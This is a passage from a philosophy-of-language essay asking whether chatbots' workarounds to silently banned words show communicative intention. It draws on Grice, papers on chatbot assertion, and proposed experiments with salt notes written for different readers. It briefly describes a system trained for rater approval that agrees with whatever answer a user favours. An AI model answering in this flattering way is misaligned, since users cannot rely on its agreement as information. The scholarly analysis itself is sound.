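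Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that speaks English\*, a language with the syntax of English but very different meanings. If every statistical pattern in its writing matched the patterns in ours, a model would learn the same weights from it and produce the same outputs, including the same workarounds. If "pot" were banned, the model would write "saucepan" whatever those words meant to the people who wrote the training text, so the replacement can't show which meanings the model expresses, or whether it expresses any. This argument is strongest for a model that learns from text alone. Many current models also train on images, and in English\* the word "pot" would accompany different pictures.

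### Words that keep their meaning without a speaker

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, agree that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions but deny that words need them to be meaningful. They describe a doctor who writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child and sends it to a nurse by mistake. He didn't intend to tell the nurse anything. But if she runs a test at four, she can fairly say that she followed his instructions, and it would be odd to tell her that the message had no meaning.

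The case depends on separating what words mean from what a speaker means by them. Neale, in *Paul Grice and the Philosophy of Language*, credits Grice with insisting on a distinction between what a sentence means, what someone says by uttering it on an occasion, and what she means by uttering it. The distinction matters under a silent ban because a reader can recover "pot" from "the thing you do pasta in" whether or not anything intended her to.

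To explain how words get their meaning without intentions, Stone and Stojnić look at how people talk. The thought of a dog activates the word "dog" in the speaker's mental store of words and, less strongly, related words such as "cat", "bark" and "bone". The speaker says whichever word is most active. Sometimes this is the wrong word, and she says "tennis bat" when she wanted "tennis racket". On their account, someone who sets out to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by accident, has made a false statement about rats. The word she has used is the one the process selected, and the conventions of the language determine what it means.

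Similarly, a token ban deliberately removes the strongest candidate, and a related one takes its place. When this happens in people, the substitute is a word the speaker did not intend. So a substitute's relatedness to the banned word is poor evidence that it was chosen to convey something.

The account also applies to Shapley's results with "two" banned. GPT-3.5's "four hands" means four hands and is false, like the statement about rats. GPT-4's "twp" is harder to classify. Stone and Stojnić hold that a badly misspelled word is still that word if the right item produced it, so whether "twp" is the word "two" or no word at all depends on the internal state behind it. The same is true of "too", which could be a misspelling of "two" or the ordinary word "too".

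Hattiangadi and Schoubye object to the idea that a model can have anything like a store of words, because "bat" receives the same vector whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment. That is true when the token enters the model, but Stone and Stojnić point out that later layers adjust the vector to the context, so "racket" has a different vector near "tennis" than near "din". They cite evidence that models distinguish fine-grained senses of words in this way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the difference tracks the neighbouring words rather than the things "racket" refers to.

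The two papers disagree about whether word meaning survives a ban, and neither treats its survival as a sign of communicative intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that the reader supplies the meaning, while Stone and Stojnić hold that convention supplies it as soon as the model produces the word.

Stone and Stojnić base their doubts about intention on how developers train chatbots. Training rewards text that scores well on a model of human raters' preferences, and nothing guarantees that this score consistently favours one proposition over another. They imagine a user who asks a system whether P or Q is right and adds that she thinks it is P. The system replies "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right. Both answers are correct, but the system's preference for "yes" has nothing to do with what the word conveys there. The score also reflects the raters' averaged tastes,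 not the beliefs of the person reading the reply. Grice further requires that the effect work through recognition of an intention, and Stone and Stojnić find it hard to see what that would amount to in such a system.

Training for approval doesn't by itself rule out meaning something. Grice distinguishes the effect a speaker primarily intends from any further effects she hopes will follow, and only the first is part of what she means. A tour guide who explains a cathedral to earn tips still means what she says about it. But her tips depend on visitors understanding her, while the system's "yes" would please its user whether or not it informed them. Whether approval depends on understanding should show in how the wording changes from one reader to another.

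### Assertion on easier terms

Some philosophers ask whether chatbots can assert things, and asserting may not require everything in Grice's definition. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, consider the thesis that chatbots are the kind of thing that can assert, and that some of what current chatbots produce is assertion. They take the thesis seriously but also find the recent objections to it weighty, and they look for a position that accommodates both.

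Suppose a company bans the word "refund" in its support chatbot, and the chatbot tells a customer that she will get her money back. She has good reason to rely on that, and if no money came, she would complain that the statement was false. This favours treating the sentence as an assertion. But her reliance depends on how she reads the sentence, and it would be just as reasonable if the chatbot had produced those words only because the ban shifted probability from "refund" to other wording.

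Butlin and Viebahn (2025) propose two requirements for assertion. A system's outputs must have the function of describing things, and the system must be open to sanctions from those it deals with. Language models without fine-tuning don't meet the first requirement, presumably because their training gives their outputs only the function of continuing a text.

Workarounds offer some evidence about that first requirement. If fine-tuning gives a model's answers the function of being correct, the model should hold on to correct answers better than its base version does when its usual words are banned. *Decoding-Level Taboo* reports this result for arithmetic in three of its four model families. The evidence is indirect because an output's function depends on what training selected for, and an operator could learn more about that from the training records.

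Workarounds couldn't show that the second requirement holds, however many there were. If the chatbot's promise of a refund is false, the customer will hold the company responsible. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr (2025) argues that treating chatbots as proxies for human agents doesn't close the gaps in responsibility for what they produce, and that this responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself. He thinks this leaves an awkward choice between denying that chatbots really speak and broadening our notion of responsibility.

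Butlin and Viebahn also consider AI systems that act as proxies, generating assertions on behalf of people. In such a case the communicative intention would belong to the person. OpenAI's example of the cook without a pot fits this well, since the operator wanted the recipe to name something else and "saucepan" does that. But a company that bans "refund" because it wants no promises of refunds has not authorised "you'll get your money back". If its chatbot writes this anyway, then on the proxy view it has failed to speak for the company, but that doesn't show that the chatbot had a communicative intention of its own.

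Even if a chatbot met Butlin and Viebahn's conditions, premise 4 would need further argument. An output can have a descriptive function, and its source can be open to sanction, without any intention that works by being recognized.

### Attributed minds and portrayed characters

Workarounds matter most to interpretationists, who hold that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them makes the best sense of its behaviour as a whole. The philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett are the best-known defenders of such views. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take a related approach to chatbots in their Whole Hog Thesis. According to Stone and Stojnić, the thesis is that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with people, which asserts, asks and commands and has beliefs and desires. Observers make sense of chatbots by attributing a whole set of attitudes at once,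 and Cappelen and Dever think these attributions work so reliably that philosophers should be slow to distrust them.

On such a view, a workaround can count as evidence of an intention even if nobody has found that intention inside the model. The same content returning in different words is part of the pattern that the intention summarises. But an interpreter must also explain the failures, such as why GPT-3.5 answered four if it wanted to tell the user how many hands people have. The attribution is also justified only if it predicts things that a simpler description misses. In the "Paris" case from AI Dungeon's developers, the list of next-token scores predicted both replacement answers. An intention to name the capital predicts the first, " paris", but would lead us to expect a more helpful second answer than "France is a country".

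Stone and Stojnić complain that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what communicative intentions could be if ChatGPT has them, given that we know how it works. An interpretationist can fairly reply that these intentions are patterns in behaviour, not components of the system. But she would then have to show that the model's behaviour fits Grice's clauses, with its choice of words varying according to what a reader can recognise, which a list of synonyms for "world" doesn't show.

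In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character, usually a helpful assistant. We can then say what the character wants or believes without applying those words literally to the model. On this view, we should expect workarounds from a model that plays its character well, because its training text contains many examples of people finding another way to say what they meant. A workaround is evidence about which character the model is playing. Similarly, when an actor playing Hamlet forgets a line and improvises another with the same meaning, the audience learns something about Hamlet but does not attribute Hamlet's intentions to the actor.

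The comparison is imperfect because the actor has intentions of his own, including to be understood by the audience. Shanahan and colleagues' discussion of twenty questions suggests how a model may differ. A chatbot claims to have thought of an object and answers the player's questions about it. If the player has it regenerate its final answer, it may name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. The chatbot need not have settled on any single object during the game.

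An experimenter can run the same check when a word is banned, by returning to the point just before the banned word and letting the model continue a hundred times. If the continuations are all fluent and in character but convey different things, no single message was fixed at that point. If they all convey the same thing, something had already fixed the content, though it may only have been the prompt.

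Mallory (2023) applies the idea of make-believe to the reader. He argues that people who find meaning in a bot's words need not be confused, and he compares learning from chatbots to learning from measuring devices. On this view, someone who reads "saucepan" and reaches for the right pan would be using the text much as she uses a kitchen thermometer. She can succeed without the model having any communicative intention. The character's intention can't support Premise 4 either, because a fictional assistant's wish to be understood exists only in the fiction and so can't have caused the output.

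### Two readers who need different words

A speaker's beliefs about her audience limit what she can intend to convey by a given phrase. Hattiangadi and Schoubye note that in British English "boot" can refer to the storage space at the back of a car. Sita can't say "There is something in the boot" to Canadians in Toronto and mean the back of the car, because she has no reason to think they will recognise what she means. So if a model's workaround expresses a communicative intention, the choice of workaround should change with what the audience can understand, which wouldn't happen if the model merely aimed to complete a text.

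Suppose an operator silently bans "salt" in every form, and a chemist asks a model for a note about what to put in the pasta water. If another chemist will read the note, "sodium chloride" will do. If her seven-year-old son will read it, he needs something like "the white stuff we shake on chips". Without the ban, the model could write "salt", which suits both readers, and we couldn't tell from the notes whether it had taken the reader into account.

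The experimenter should give the notes written for a child and those written for a chemist to both kinds of reader, and ask them what to add. Suppose children correctly guess salt from 80% of the notes written for a child and 30% of those written for a chemist. The 50-point gap measures how far the wording fits the reader. Chemists would probably understand both kinds of note, so most of the information would come from the children's answers. These guesses test whether the wording fits the reader, unlike those in the Taboo experiment, which didn't vary the intended reader.

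Learned associations could produce much of that gap. A prompt that mentions a seven-year-old makes childish vocabulary more likely, whether or not the model aims to be understood. One way to distinguish that aim from association is to give the reader knowledge that is unusual for a child. In a second version, the prompt mentions that the chemist has labelled all the jars in her kitchen with chemical names, and that her son finds things by their labels. Now "sodium chloride" is the best choice for the boy. A model that matches its vocabulary to his age will still write about chips, while one that chooses words he can recognise should switch. The model might have learned to switch from text in which people adapt to their readers, but people also learn this from others, and a model would be much less likely to switch without some sensitivity to what this reader knows.

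Another problem is that the chemist has asked for a note to a particular person, so the aim of being understood comes from her. The facts about the reader should therefore appear in passing earlier in the conversation, with no request to take them into account. Even then, a chatbot's training to be helpful may give it a general aim of being understood. This wouldn't make the aim unreal, but a base model would be a useful comparison.

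Passing this test would support only the first of Grice's clauses. A program that replaced long words according to the reader's known vocabulary could pass it, and no one would say that the program intended the reader to recognise its intention. Supporting the other two clauses would require a workaround that succeeds only if the reader takes it as an attempt to convey something. "It rhymes with malt" is an example, because it helps only a reader who is looking for a word that the writer can't use.

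So a second experiment could tell the model about the ban and vary only whether the reader also knows about it. Both readers would have the same vocabulary. A writer who relies on recognition should sometimes give the informed reader a hint of this kind, and give the uninformed reader a plain description. If the model offered rhymes to both, or to neither, the result would not support the third clause. The prompt would again need care, because mentioning a shared secret word may lead the model to produce riddles like those from party games in its training text.

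Two recent studies are relevant to parts of this test, although both examine what models infer from other people's messages rather than how models choose words for a reader. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, asked whether models register what a person wants from a reply. In the test conversations, someone shares something she has made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either appreciation or criticism. Her final message is the same either way, and only an earlier clause shows which she wants.

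Kwon trained a probe on each model's internal state just before its reply. In all six open models he compared, the probe identified the sender's wish perfectly, even for phrasings it had not seen in training. A program that used only the words did no better than chance on those phrasings. When the message merely implied the wish, for instance by mentioning that the object was a birthday present for the sender's mother, the probe was right 87–95% of the time, though the wish was also easier to predict from the words alone in these messages.

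Three of the six models often didn't act on the information. They kept to appreciation in only 57–65% of their replies to people who wanted it, and offered unrequested feedback in the rest. When Kwon pushed the models' internal states in a direction related to the probe's, the share of replies that kept to appreciation rose to 85–98%. He had to search for a layer where the push worked, so the result doesn't show that the models normally use this direction. But it suggests that a model could fail the salt test even with the relevant facts about the boy available in its internal states. If a model failed, an experimenter could use a probe to find out whether it hadn't registered the boy's knowledge of the labels or had registered it but not used it.

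Grice's third clause requires a speaker to have some idea of what her audience will infer. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) used 271 items to test how well models draw such inferences themselves. In one, Bo offers to help, and Aya replies that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks. This implies that Bo could do it. If Aya adds that Cai must have got around to it by now, Bo should drop the idea. The models had to recognise the implied belief and then become less confident of it after the second remark.

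The strongest models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, matched people at recognising some types of implied belief, such as taking "some" to suggest "not all". But models struggled to do better than chance on remarks from real conversations. Poor comprehension makes it less likely that a model can use hints skilfully, though it doesn't prove that the model would also choose its words badly.

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also ran a control that the salt test should copy. When they withheld the context or the remark itself, models often still picked the right belief, probably because it was already the more plausible one. A model might similarly write "the white stuff we shake on chips" in most of its notes, whoever the reader was. The experimenter therefore needs a third set of notes, written with no information about the reader, to see which paraphrase the model uses by default.
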